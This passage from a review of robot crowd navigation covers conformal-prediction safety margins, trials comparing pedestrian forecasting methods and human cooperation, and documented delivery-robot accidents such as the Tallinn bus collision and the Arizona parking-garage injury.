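| One person, one step | 0.73 m | 52 cm |
| Ten people, one step | 0.97 m | 28 cm |
| Ten people, 20 steps | 1.22 m | 3 cm |

Large margins can bring back the freezing robot problem, in which every path looks unsafe. The guarantee also applies only if the planner finds an acceptable path at every step.

Dividing the failure rate makes the margins larger than necessary. In a simulation with three pedestrians and 20 steps, 498 of 500 test walks stayed inside their margins throughout, more than the target of 475. Replanning recovers some of the lost efficiency, because each forecast then has to hold only until the next one. It cut the average score of the robot's path, where lower is better, from 414 to 367. In a driving simulator with four pedestrians, the car came too close in one of 100 runs, when the target allowed up to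 five. This result is weaker support for the theorem, because the researchers let the planner relax the distance rule when it would otherwise have found no path, and used the smallest of several possible margins.

### When the robot changes how people walk

The ranking argument works only if the new walk comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Lindemann and colleagues therefore assume that the robot's movements don't change how people walk. They consider this roughly true for a vehicle that drives cautiously, but not for a robot that comes too close to someone.

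Suppose engineers record 99 walks near a robot that waits for everyone. The forecasts are accurate, so the safety margin is small, and the planner starts passing closer to people. People then slow down or step aside, which the predictor did not learn from the earlier walks, and its errors grow. New recordings would give a larger margin, but that would change the robot's path and people's behavior again. The assumption that new walks will resemble the recorded ones is weakest in dense crowds, where a robot can get through only if people make room for it.

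In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that ignores this reaction. The margin around the prediction was supposed to contain the pedestrian's path 90 percent of the time. When they calibrated the margin once and left it fixed at about 0.54 meters, it almost never did. A path outside the margin was a failed forecast, not necessarily a collision.

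One reply is to keep adjusting the margin while the robot drives. In the simplest form, the margin grows after every miss and shrinks slightly after every success:

$$
q_{k+1} = q_k + \eta\,(\text{miss}_k - \delta)
$$

Here miss is 1 if the person was outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With δ = 5 percent and η = 0.2 meters, a miss adds 19 centimeters to the margin and a success removes 1 centimeter. Nineteen successes cancel one miss, so misses settle at about one in twenty, even if people change their behavior.

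*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses margins of this kind as a shield that rules out unsafe actions while the robot plans. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives them to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Under conditions like those in training, the robot reached its goal in 96.9 percent of runs, with about a quarter as many collisions as earlier methods. It also coped better when people's speeds changed, when they followed a different walking rule, and when they moved in groups. These results suggest that adaptive margins help with the kinds of change that the researchers simulated.

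Circular margins waste space when errors are larger in one direction than another. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces the circles with ellipses that adapt to recent errors. If forecasts are off by up to 0.8 meters along a person's path but only 0.3 meters sideways, an ellipse covers about 0.75 square meters, compared with about 2 for a circle.

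The weakness of the adaptive approach is that it promises only a long-run average. In 1,000 steps with a 5 percent failure rate, all 50 misses could happen in the one crowded doorway where the robot most needs its margin. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, spell out what such a promise covers. Their planner first finds an efficient path, treating the margins as costs, then checks that path against them. If it fails, the robot tries a set of prepared maneuvers such as slowing down or turning while braking, and if none of those passes, it brakes anyway. The share of steps on which the robot comes too close to someone is at most

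$$
\delta + r_T + \text{share of steps with an undetected person or no approved action}
$$

The last part rightly counts the hard cases, but it can make the bound loose in a dense crowd, where the robot may often have no approved action. The term *r_T* shrinks slowly as the number of steps *T* grows. If its tuning constant is 1 and the robot updates ten times a second, *r_T* is still about 15 percentage points after an hour. The method did well in simulations and on a four-legged robot, and those results are stronger evidence for the design than the bound is.

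A second reply gives a guarantee for each run instead of an average. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues have the robot repeat one plan many times, 1,000 in the car example, and calculate the margin *q* that this plan needs. Before changing the plan, they enlarge the margin by the most that the change could affect people. A new margin leads to a new plan, so they solve for both together. When the old margin *r* is larger than *q*, the new one is

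$$
r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa r}{1 + \kappa}
$$

where κ measures how strongly a change in the margin feeds back into people's movements through the plan. If the old margin is 2 meters, the data call for 0.5 and κ is 0.25, the new margin is 0.8 meters. The extra 0.3 meters covers reactions that nobody has observed yet. In the car example, the margin settled at 0.78 meters, and the pedestrian stayed inside it at the promised rate of 90 percent.

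This answers the objection in principle, but a robot in a public place can hardly meet the conditions. Engineers need a known safe starting margin and a limit on how strongly people can react, and a startled person may exceed any limit they choose. The robot also has to follow each plan without adjusting it on the way, and the margins are guaranteed to settle only if κ is below one third. A robot that makes the same short crossing all day comes closest to meeting these conditions. For one that meets new crowds in new places, conformal margins are better treated as evidence of how often forecasts fail than as a guarantee about the next encounter.

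### Error margins in a planner

In *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation* (November 2026), Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues ran 300 pairs of simulations in which a wheeled robot drove past a moving object. Both runs in a pair had the same random disturbances, but the planner included a margin for prediction errors in only one. With the margin, the number of runs with contact fell from 30 (10.0 percent) to 4 (1.33 percent). The robot took 0.68 seconds longer on a trip of about 22 seconds, and its average closest distance to the object rose from 0.99 to 1.24 meters. It reached its goal in all 600 runs.

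The planner sets each margin by averaging the squares of the last 20 errors, dividing by a chosen failure level and taking the square root, rather than by conformal prediction. If that average were exact, Markov's inequality would limit how often an error could exceed the margin. Because the average is only an estimate from 20 errors, Febbraro and colleagues claim no guarantee. At a failure level of 5 percent, the margin equals the square root of the sum of the 20 squared errors, so it is always at least as large as the largest of those errors.

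They also used recorded runs to compare this margin with others designed for the same 5 percent level:

| Method | Average margin | Errors beyond the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Markov's inequality, last 20 errors | 0.53 m | 1.0% |
| Fixed margin, calibrated on 50 separate runs | 0.21 m | 5.4% |
| Quantile of the last 20 errors | 0.21 m | 10.0% |
| Bell curve fitted to the last 20 errors | 0.18 m | 12.7% |

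The fixed margin, which is the closest to ordinary conformal prediction, nearly met its target with less than half the space. But the researchers did not have the robot drive with it, so the study can't show whether a smaller margin would have prevented as many contacts.

The moving object was a single cube with a nominal speed of 0.3 m/s. It followed the same prescribed disturbances whatever the robot did, so the simulation left out the reactions to the robot that make conformal guarantees fail among people. Each run did include a sudden change of behavior, from steady motion to random disturbances. When the disturbances began, more than 99 percent of the forecasts for 1.4 and 1.6 seconds ahead were off by more than the margin, because the 20 stored errors came from the steady motion. A pedestrian who stops abruptly to answer a phone would cause the same problem.

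## Whether better predictions and human cooperation help in trials with people

Much of the work on learned pedestrian models assumes that more accurate predictions will let a robot keep a smaller margin, that a robot will need less free space if it can count on people to make room, or both. Trials with people have so far given little support to the first assumption and mixed support to the second.

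### Constant velocity on the standard recordings

Doubts about learned prediction began with tests on recorded data. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Christoph Schöller and colleagues compared the constant-velocity model with neural networks on the five ETH/UCY scenes. Constant velocity had an ADE of 0.39 meters over 4.8 seconds, while the two best networks that predicted a single path had 0.44 and 0.45. To compare it with generative models under best-of-20 scoring, they drew 20 straight lines per person, each turned by a random angle. The closest line had an average error of 0.28 meters, compared with 0.32 for the closest Social GAN prediction.

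Schöller and colleagues then looked for the reason. Most people at HOTEL walk at right angles to the main direction in the other scenes. A simple network trained on those other scenes had learned their usual walking directions, and its error at HOTEL was 1.59 meters. The error fell to 0.30 meters when the researchers gave the network the steps between positions instead of the positions themselves and rotated the training tracks at random. Cutting the history from eight positions to the latest step changed the errors by about a centimeter. The researchers also gave the networks the true future positions of each person's 12 nearest neighbors, which no robot could have, and the errors did not fall. Either the networks could not use this information, or people in these scenes rarely change course for one another.

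Neural predictors have since become more accurate than randomized constant velocity, which predicts randomly turned straight lines. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes steady improvement on ETH/UCY from hand-written rules to neural networks and language models. The best errors are now around 0.20 meters, about 8 centimeters lower than those of randomized constant velocity. *TrajEvo* (2025) used a language model to write and improve prediction rules. Of the rules tested, only its best one was more accurate than randomized constant velocity, which was more accurate than the social force model. The strongest neural networks were more accurate than all of these rules.

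Learned predictors' advantage over constant velocity also shrinks near a robot. *A Study in Zucker* (Day and Karamouzas, 2023) recorded six students walking around a lobby with a 42-centimeter-tall robot. Constant velocity had an average displacement error of 0.20 meters over 3.2 seconds, and two neural predictors had errors of 0.15 and 0.16 meters. The same networks improved more on constant velocity in the UCY recordings, which contain no robot. The scoring also favored the networks, because it counted only the best of their five predictions, while constant velocity made one.

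### Swapping forecasts on a real robot

Poddar and colleagues tested whether a forecast's accuracy matters when a planner uses it. They gave one planner three kinds of forecast: constant velocity, one path from Social GAN, or 20 paths from Social GAN. A self-balancing robot with a preferred speed of 0.8 m/s crossed a room of 3.6 by 4.5 meters. In some runs, three people walked normally between the corners. In others, one person either walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot or crossed the room and quickly turned back. The table gives the ADE in meters.

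| People's behavior | Constant velocity | Social GAN, one path | Social GAN, 20 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people walking normally | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| One person who avoids nothing | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| One person who turns back | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Best-of-20 scoring flatters the last column. With one path each, Social GAN beat constant velocity only when people walked normally.

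Neither the robot's closest distance to a person nor its travel time differed significantly between the three forecasts. There were only 20 runs per forecast with three people and 10 in each of the other conditions, so only a large difference would have shown up. Runs with lower forecast errors tended to be safer and quicker, but the relationship was weak. Participants said informally that the robot was more predictable and comfortable with Social GAN, which neither measure would capture.

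Poddar's group offers two explanations. First, even the best forecasts were often off by nearly a meter, a large error for a room that size. Second, Social GAN predicted the robot's path along with everyone else's, but the planner could choose a different one. When it did, the forecast for the people was based on a robot movement that never happened.

### Two people, one robot and a small room

Stratton and colleagues ran a much larger trial at the University of Michigan and a laboratory in Toulouse. Technical faults reduced the 96 participants to 80 for analysis, 40 at each site. Participants built towers from colored blocks, two people at a time, in a 3.5-by-3.5-meter workspace. Each person fetched blocks from one side and stacked them on the other, so they kept crossing paths with each other and with the robot, which drove between the same workstations, supposedly to monitor their progress.

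Each pair completed five trials of about three and a half minutes, with the conditions in a balanced order. Four conditions used the same planner, settings and speed limit of 0.3 m/s, and differed only in the forecast. In one of these, the robot ignored people. In the other three, it predicted that they would stand still, keep their current velocity, or follow the most likely future from the Human Scene Transformer. The fifth condition used CoHAN, a joint planner that assumes the robot and people will both act to avoid each other.

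The table gives the ADE in meters and people's average discomfort ratings on a nine-point scale. The ratings come from the published data of the same study, which *Bi3* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes. They cover the 57 people who released their survey answers, 17 of them at Michigan.

| Forecast | Error, Michigan | Error, Toulouse | Discomfort, Michigan | Discomfort, Toulouse |
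|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, people ignored | – | – | 2.79 | 3.12 |
| Standing still | 1.44 | 1.25 | 2.73 | 2.42 |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 | 0.93 | 2.87 | 2.35 |
| Transformer | 1.20 | 1.09 | 3.00 | 2.28 |
| Joint planner | 1.51 | 0.95 | 2.95 | 3.20 |

Constant-velocity prediction was the most accurate at both sites. The joint planner came second at Toulouse, 2 centimeters behind, but people there found it the least comfortable, slightly worse than a robot that ignored them. The transformer was less accurate than either, but it had the lowest discomfort rating at Toulouse and the most positive comments overall. At Michigan, the average ratings differed by less than 0.3, and individual answers varied far more.

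Stratton's group measured productivity as the number of goals per second that the people and the robot reached. Both the people and the team as a whole were less productive when the forecasts were more accurate. The team was more productive with the robot that ignored people than with either the transformer or the joint planner. The low speed limit probably explains much of this, since people can easily walk around a robot moving at 0.3 m/s, and a robot that never waits reaches its own goals sooner.

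Lower prediction error also did not come with a lower reported workload or less discomfort. The one clear benefit was that people changed speed less abruptly when the predictions were better. Their paths were also more direct at Michigan, but less direct at Toulouse.

The forecast errors are very large for a room only 3.5 meters wide. Constant-velocity prediction was off by 0.39 meters on ETH/UCY with the same history and horizon, and by two to three times as much in this trial. The trial therefore compares poor forecasts with somewhat less poor ones, and we can't tell from it what a forecast with an error of 0.3 meters would have achieved.

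### Why equal errors can produce different behavior

Average displacement error (ADE) measures how far off a forecast is but not in which direction. Suppose a woman walking at 1 m/s will cross the robot's path in two seconds, and the robot needs 2.5 seconds to get clear of that point. One predictor expects her to walk at 0.7 m/s and another at 1.3 m/s. After one, two and three seconds, each is off by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 meters, so both have an ADE of 0.6 meters.

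The first predictor estimates that she will reach the crossing point in 2.9 seconds, so the robot goes first and is still in her way when she arrives. The second estimates 1.5 seconds, so the robot waits and passes behind her.

Stratton's group checked whether such differences occur in practice. They sorted the forecasts into narrow bands of ADE and, within each band, measured the errors in predicted speed and directness. Both errors varied widely, even among forecasts with low ADE. This also explains how the transformer could produce smoother robot motion than constant velocity despite a larger average error.

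The timing of an error also matters. The ADE gives the last of the 12 predicted positions the same weight as the first, but a robot that replans frequently usually has time to correct an error 4.8 seconds ahead. It doesn't have time to correct an error about who will reach a doorway first. *AToM* (2025), which updates its model of each person over repeated encounters, gives an example in which the robot goes first and a collision occurs when the forecast is wrong, but the robot waits when the updated model predicts that the person will go first. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but they make the best case for prediction because the forecast decides the outcome.

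The planner also matters when the forecast is the same. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis had 45 people repeatedly pass a robot head-on in a hallway two meters wide. All five planners used constant-velocity forecasts. With a plain planner, which only avoided collisions, it became clear only 0.3 seconds before the closest point that the robot and the person would pass at a comfortable distance. With a planner that exaggerated the robot's movement toward the side on which they were already starting to pass, this was clear 1.6 seconds before. People also rated this planner as more competent, at 5.75 on a nine-point scale compared with 5.05 for the plain planner.

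### Who gives way

Joint planners depend on people helping to avoid collisions. To measure this, Stratton's group looked at moments when a person and the robot were on course to collide, and scored whether each one's next movement eased the conflict (a positive score) or made it worse.

At Toulouse, the robot scored 0.18 for collision avoidance and people scored 0.02. At Michigan, the robot scored 0.03 and people scored −0.04, which means that on average people moved slightly toward the collision. The Michigan robot weighed about a ninth as much as the one at Toulouse, and people often reached around it to pick up or place a block. The joint planner's forecasts assume that people will do their share to avoid collisions, which may explain why the forecasts at Michigan were worse than predicting that everyone would stand still.

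Stratton's group suspect that the robot's size made the difference, but the sites also differed in culture and age mix, so the trial can't isolate the effect of size. People also fared worse in some ways when the robot moved more efficiently. At Toulouse, people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and they reported more discomfort when it moved faster and more directly. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took longer detours.

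The hallway experiment suggests the opposite. The robot did only 9 to 23 percent of the collision avoidance, depending on the planner, and people did the rest. The robot was closely related to the Michigan one, and the study took place at the same university.

The hallway study's measure of cooperation divides up only the movements that reduced a conflict, while the tower study's also subtracts movements that made it worse. The tasks differed too. In a hallway, the person and the robot want to get past each other, and the person can do this with a small sidestep. In the tower task, the robot often stood exactly where somebody needed to put a block. People seem willing to step around a robot in their way but much less willing to let it go first when both want the same spot.

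This also helps explain the cafeteria trial, in which joint planning was about twice as safe as separate predictions. Walkers there were mostly passing through, and the crowd was dense enough for the freezing robot problem to arise. Two people in Stratton's workspace are only 0.16 per square meter. They are uncomfortably close to the robot because they can't get far from it, but there are still gaps it can use without anyone's cooperation. The tower trial is therefore evidence against assuming equal cooperation everywhere, but weaker evidence about crowds in which a robot can't move without cooperation.

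A robot that tries to cooperate can also confuse people. Day and Karamouzas found in a lobby experiment that two planners that anticipated collisions disrupted people's walking at least as much as one that drove straight ahead at constant speed. Their explanation is that people quickly saw that the straight-driving robot would not react and adjusted early, but had to guess what the robot would do when it also adjusted. Participants in Stratton's trial similarly described the robot that ignored them as "more predictable".

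### How people behave around robots

Cooperation is only one way people respond to a robot. For *PeRoI*, Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025) filmed two outdoor sites from above with no robot, a stationary robot or a moving one, and labeled each person's response. Some people kept away from the robot, some walked past as if it weren't there, and some went up to it. A robot dog attracted the most people when standing still. The social force model and its extensions usually include only a repulsion from the robot, so people who approach are a particular problem for them. Agrawal's group instead treats approaching as a temporary change of destination, after which the person continues on the original route.

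Their sample probably understates curiosity. They removed tracks in which people lingered or circled, to limit the data to ordinary walking, but a person who stops to inspect a robot may do either. Also, most of the people filmed were university students and staff.

One problem on city streets is that people don't see the robot. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes office workers in a business district who were looking down at their phones and stopped suddenly or nearly collided with knee-high delivery robots. In a slower, more residential district, families and older people were more curious. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) adds that some people there opened the lids of parked robots while waiting for their food. The two works seem to describe the same fieldwork, so they count as one piece of evidence. Neither reports how often any of this happened.

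To measure the effect of distraction, Goyal's group had another 45 people walk the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They walked at 0.96 m/s on average, compared with 1.11 m/s for the undistracted group, and the robot had to change speed more abruptly, with an average acceleration of 1.70 m/s² instead of 1.34. Distracted people rated all the planners about the same, but they still settled on a passing side earlier when the robot signaled one clearly. A robot's movements can therefore help people who aren't paying it full attention, though these participants still looked up often enough to walk to an easel and put a sticker on it.

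Some pedestrians also help robots. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites observations of people in Estonia freeing delivery robots stuck in snow, and of people in a US city who sometimes helped and sometimes walked past. It also warns that the robots can become sidewalk obstacles for people with mobility disabilities.

The controlled trials offer no evidence on children or on people with impaired sight or mobility, for whom the assumptions behind cooperation are weakest. Nobody in Stratton's analysis was over 39. Day and Karamouzas's six participants were 23 to 30, with no known difficulty walking and normal or corrected vision. Someone who can't see the robot gets no information from a clear sideways movement. A wheelchair user can't sidestep, and a child may run toward the robot. A planner that relies on any of them to do half of the avoiding will plan to pass too close.

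### What recordings without robots leave out

When a robot joins the crowd, a predictor trained on ETH/UCY is applied to situations unlike its training data (distribution shift) and has to treat the robot as another pedestrian.

Day and Karamouzas calculated how soon two people, or a person and a robot, would collide if neither changed speed or direction, and compared how often short times occurred with how often they would occur by chance. In the UCY recordings, pedestrians practically never come within 0.3 seconds of colliding with one another. People did come that close to colliding with the small robot, apparently because they knew they could step around it at the last moment. A network trained on UCY would therefore predict that people turn away from the robot earlier than they do. The study had only six participants and used a small robot, so the result may not extend to larger machines.

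People's behavior also depends on how the robot drives, and it changes as they get used to the robot. In *AToM*, a person walked more efficiently over repeated rounds, apparently after learning how the robot avoids collisions. Recordings made with one robot may therefore not reflect how people will move around a different robot, or around the same robot later.

Recordings that include a robot are the obvious remedy, but there are few of them. Only 260 of PeRoI's 18,669 tracks come from people near a moving robot, and an operator steered that robot along a fixed path. Training on such recordings does not always help, either. In pilot runs for Stratton's trial, people preferred the robot when its transformer was trained on ZARA1, a street scene with no robot, rather than on JRDB. The robot in JRDB often stood still, so the data may have contained little information about how people maneuver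 around a robot.

In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when a robot learns to expect the wrong responses from people. A policy trained among people who ignore the robot was safe but took long detours, while one trained among people who all yield moved efficiently but collided with people who did not yield. The researchers therefore had the robot estimate from each person's recent movements whether that person was reacting to it, and adjust how cautiously it moved. Across five kinds of simulated crowd, this robot's paths were 17 percent shorter than the first policy's, and it succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than the second.

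By their argument, a robot should not always widen its margin after a wrong forecast. If the forecast assumed that people would not react to the robot and someone steps aside, the forecast is wrong, but the robot has more room, which a wider margin would waste. The difficulty is telling these mistakes from the ones that call for a wider margin. The estimator was correct about 85 percent of the time in simulation. On PeRoI's tracks of real people near a moving robot, its balanced accuracy was 73 percent, where guessing would give 50.

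### An experiment that could decide

These trials arguably put learned prediction at a disadvantage. Stratton's transformer was not trained on data from a room like the one it was tested in, and the planner used only the most likely predicted future, so it could not account for the others. Motion capture also helped the simplest alternative, the constant-velocity model, which is sensitive to noise because it calculates speed from two positions. If a robot's own sensors place each position 5 centimeters off at random, and the positions are 0.4 seconds apart, the speed will typically be off by about 0.18 m/s, which puts the predicted position off by about 0.85 meters after 4.8 seconds. Smoothing the positions first reduces this error but delays the response to a sudden turn.

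Constant-velocity prediction with frequent replanning has matched neural predictors in two trials with real robots, and it takes almost no computation. Smoother motion may not need better forecasts either, since Jafari and colleagues found that pedestrians preferred a remote-controlled robot, apparently for its smoothness. But these results come from small rooms with perfect tracking, and nobody has shown the same at walking speed in a busy station. Stratton's robot was also slow enough that most forecasting mistakes were harmless.

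Supporters of joint planning can cite the cafeteria and hallway trials, and the fact that Stratton's version of CoHAN lacked its usual ability to back away and replanned only eight times a second. But they can no longer assume that people will do an equal share of avoiding collisions. The evidence is more favorable to models that let this share vary from person to person, provided that the robot can estimate each person's share in time.

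A trial that could decide between them would send one robot through a real crowd at about 1 m/s, using only its own sensors. The robot would switch at random between constant velocity, a neural predictor trained on people near that robot, and a joint planner, and no one in the crowd would know which was running. The crowd would need to exceed half a person per square meter for part of the day, since joint planning should matter most at those densities. The researchers would count emergency stops and measure delays for both the people and the robot. If 10 percent of crossings were truly unsafe with one planner and 5 percent with another, telling the two apart reliably would take about 430 crossings with each, whereas the cafeteria trial had at most 126 per planner.

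Future trials could test which prediction errors matter by altering a good forecast to underestimate people's speed in some runs and overestimate it in others. Running a small and a large robot at each of two sites would also show whether people at Michigan gave way less because the robot was small or because of the location.

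## What accidents in public places show about the cause of harm

Most of the known robot accidents on streets and campuses are more likely to have been caused by errors such as misreading a traffic light or reversing into someone right behind the robot than by wrong predictions of how people would move. So far, these accidents give little support to the assumption, made in much of the research on pedestrian models, that robots hurt people because they predict their movements wrongly. But public records are too limited to show how often wrong predictions do harm.

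### From a wrong forecast to contact

Suppose a delivery robot moving at 1 m/s is three meters from the point where it will cross a man's path. The man is four meters from that point and walking at 1.4 m/s, but the robot predicts a speed of 1.0 m/s. It therefore plans to cross while he is still a meter away. In the three seconds the robot takes to get there, he walks 4.2 meters instead of the predicted 3, and the two collide.

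For this to happen, the forecast error has to last. After one second the man is already 0.4 meters ahead of the forecast, and the robot is still two meters from his path. If the robot measures his speed again and brakes at 1.5 m/s², it stops in 33 centimeters. Even after two seconds it has enough room to stop. A wrong forecast therefore leads to contact mainly when the robot doesn't correct it in time, or when the person changes speed or direction at the last moment.

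A robot can also hit someone when its forecast is right, or when it has none. If its sensors miss a person, it can't predict where that person will go. A planner with a bad rule for reversing can back into someone whose position it knows. Software can misread a traffic light and send the robot into the road, and a remote operator can make a driving mistake. After a remotely driven taxi crashed in Tallinn, its operator Bliq said the vehicle's systems had worked normally and blamed human error, according to IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*.

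To tell these causes apart, engineers could replay the robot's logs with the person's real path in place of the forecast and check whether the robot would have acted differently. No such logs are public for the accidents below, so sorting them by cause relies on video, witnesses and company statements.

### Red lights

At about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026, a robot operated by Starship Technologies entered a crosswalk in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and the bus hit the robot. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

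Starship blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot accidents. The company rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. Its operations chief, Pepe Aaviksoo, also said that a light sensor had not worked properly, according to 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026). On this account, the accident happened because the robot misread the signal, and a better forecast of pedestrian motion would not have prevented it.

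Even after misreading the light, the robot would have had a reason to wait if it had detected the bus and predicted its path. Starship's reported explanation doesn't cover whether the robot detected the bus.

The two companies also disagree about what the robot did after the collision. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported that the robot left before police arrived. Starship replied that it had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. The transport company wants police to establish what happened. The Machine Record does not link to any court or regulator's document on the case.

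In an earlier collision in Tallinn, in April 2020, a delivery robot struck the right wheel of a turning bus, injuring no one. The robot could have predicted that the bus would go straight, or its sensors could have missed the bus. In Philadelphia in May 2026, an Avride robot entered a crosswalk against a stop signal and collided with a truck, damaging one of the robot's wheels.

### Reversing and turning into people

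The best-documented injury to a pedestrian happened on September 22, 2023, at an Arizona State University parking garage. The campus police report, Van Buhler's *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (2023), includes an analyst's description of video from two cameras. A Starship robot drove past a 73-year-old parking attendant, and she began to walk behind it. When she was almost directly behind it, it suddenly reversed and knocked her onto her back. It then drove forward several feet and reversed toward her again while she lay on the ground.

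An Arizona woman sued Starship in July 2026, alleging that a delivery robot rammed her repeatedly, according to Wilkins (2026), *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*. But a video analyst wrote that the robot stopped before hitting her again, and she told an officer only that it had tried to. The officer saw a cut about four inches long on her arm, and she complained of back pain. The spinal fracture cited in her lawsuit was diagnosed later, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026).

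Starship told reporters that its robot made contact with Perez, the attendant, "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle", according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize* (2024). The robot had backed up for a car shortly before. But the officer wrote that no vehicle was trying to enter the garage when the robot changed direction "the second time when it struck Perez". This contradicts Starship if he counted the reversal for the car as the first, but not if he meant the reversal after Perez fell.

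On either reading, a wrong forecast of her walking is an unlikely cause. Even a forecast that she would stay where she was would have put her in or very near the robot's way. During the last reversal she was lying on the ground, so there was hardly any movement to predict. The more likely failures are in detecting people behind the robot, in the rule for backing away from cars, or in remote control. Her lawsuit alleges that the software and sensors were defective and that a remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026).

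In a similar but smaller case in Philadelphia in April 2026, an Avride robot bumped a 25-year-old woman from behind at a street corner, and she says it came at her once or twice more. She got away with a scratch when the light changed. Avride said its robot was "completing a turning maneuver that had already been initiated", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). She seems to have been waiting to cross, so a forecast that she would stand still would again have been about right. A bad forecast might explain the first bump, but a robot that keeps pushing after contact has a planning or sensing problem.

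### The cyclist in Jersey City

Conor Shannon, 32, alleges that an Avride robot darted into a bike lane in front of him at about 5 p.m. on October 22, 2025. He went over the handlebars and suffered a concussion and a broken clavicle, according to the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026). He also says the robot started to leave and a bystander blocked it. Avride confirmed that it knew of the incident but declined to comment on a legal matter. On May 11, News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026) described the case as a lawsuit, but his lawyer had not filed one by May 15.

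A wrong forecast of a person's motion could explain this case more easily than the others. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s covers ten meters in two seconds. A model that treated him as a pedestrian walking at normal speed would expect him to cover less than three, so the robot could enter the lane believing it was clear. A constant-velocity forecast would avoid this mistake if the robot had measured his speed. Parked cars may instead have hidden him, or the robot's map may not have marked the bike lane. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these caused the accident without the robot's data.

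### Glass and blocked sidewalks

Some robots crash into stationary objects. Delivery robots broke the glass of bus shelters in Chicago and Valence without injuring anyone, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents. The entry attributes the crashes to navigation failures. Glass is hard for some sensors to detect, as RHINO's builders learned in the museum.

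A robot can also cause trouble by standing still. 404 Media reported that Starship robots at a university in Charlotte regularly got stuck at traffic lights, for up to 15 minutes. If one stops on a curb ramp, a wheelchair user in the road may have no other way onto the sidewalk. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* warned of such obstruction. A robot that blocks the ramp still counts as passively safe because it isn't moving.

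Pedestrian models may matter more for harm from robots stopping in bad places than for collisions, because a robot with the freezing robot problem will sometimes freeze in such a place. The stops in Charlotte seem to have had a different cause, since those robots were apparently waiting for remote help to cross the street.

NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's resource center for walking and cycling, lists a September 2025 CBS report about a West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy who collided with a delivery robot. The center's summary doesn't describe how the collision happened, so the case can't be sorted by cause.

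### Large fleets, no accident rate

Starship has 2,700 robots at 270 locations, and they cross roads 100,000 times a day, or about 37 times per robot, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. The company has recorded more than ten million deliveries and about 200 million crossings, and it uses the crossings to train its AI models.

Other companies publish less. Avride estimated that its sidewalk robots had delivered tens of thousands of meals in three cities, according to NJBIZ's *Uber Eats, Avride expand robot food delivery in Jersey City*. Avride told the Inquirer that it has no public data on incidents or complaints. Serve Robotics, whose robot hit the Chicago shelter, says its robots have made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a serious incident, but it decides what counts as serious.

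These numbers can't be turned into an accident rate, partly because nobody knows how many accidents there were. If Starship's robots entered a crossing against the light once in every million crossings, it would have happened about 200 times so far and would now happen every ten days. Most of those errors would hurt nobody and never reach the news. Reporting an injury also takes effort, and the woman in Philadelphia made about ten phone calls over half a day to report hers.

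Complaints collected by opponents are no better as a measure. A petition against sidewalk robots in Chicago has gathered more than 4,300 signatures and more than 1,000 incident reports. This is evidence of widespread annoyance, but residents submitted the reports themselves, and people who dislike the robots are more likely to submit one.

The other missing number is exposure, meaning how far the robots drove and how many people they met. Road crossings are a poor substitute, since the attendant in Arizona was on a sidewalk. Suppose two fleets each have ten contacts with people:

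| | Quiet suburb | Busy downtown |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 1,000,000 km | 100,000 km |
| People met per kilometer | 10 | 500 |
| Contacts per million kilometers | 10 | 100 |
| Contacts per million people met | 1 | 0.2 |

The downtown fleet's accident rate is ten times as high per kilometer but one-fifth as high per person met. Encounters are the better basis for judging a pedestrian model, because a robot on an empty sidewalk has no pedestrians to predict. The number of deliveries doesn't measure distance or encounters.

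### What companies must do after an accident

In Pennsylvania, companies must report an incident to the state transportation department within 24 hours. The department can suspend a company that breaks the reporting rules and revoke its authorization if its robots can't operate safely. Avride's report of the bump in Philadelphia was the first official report of its kind in the state.

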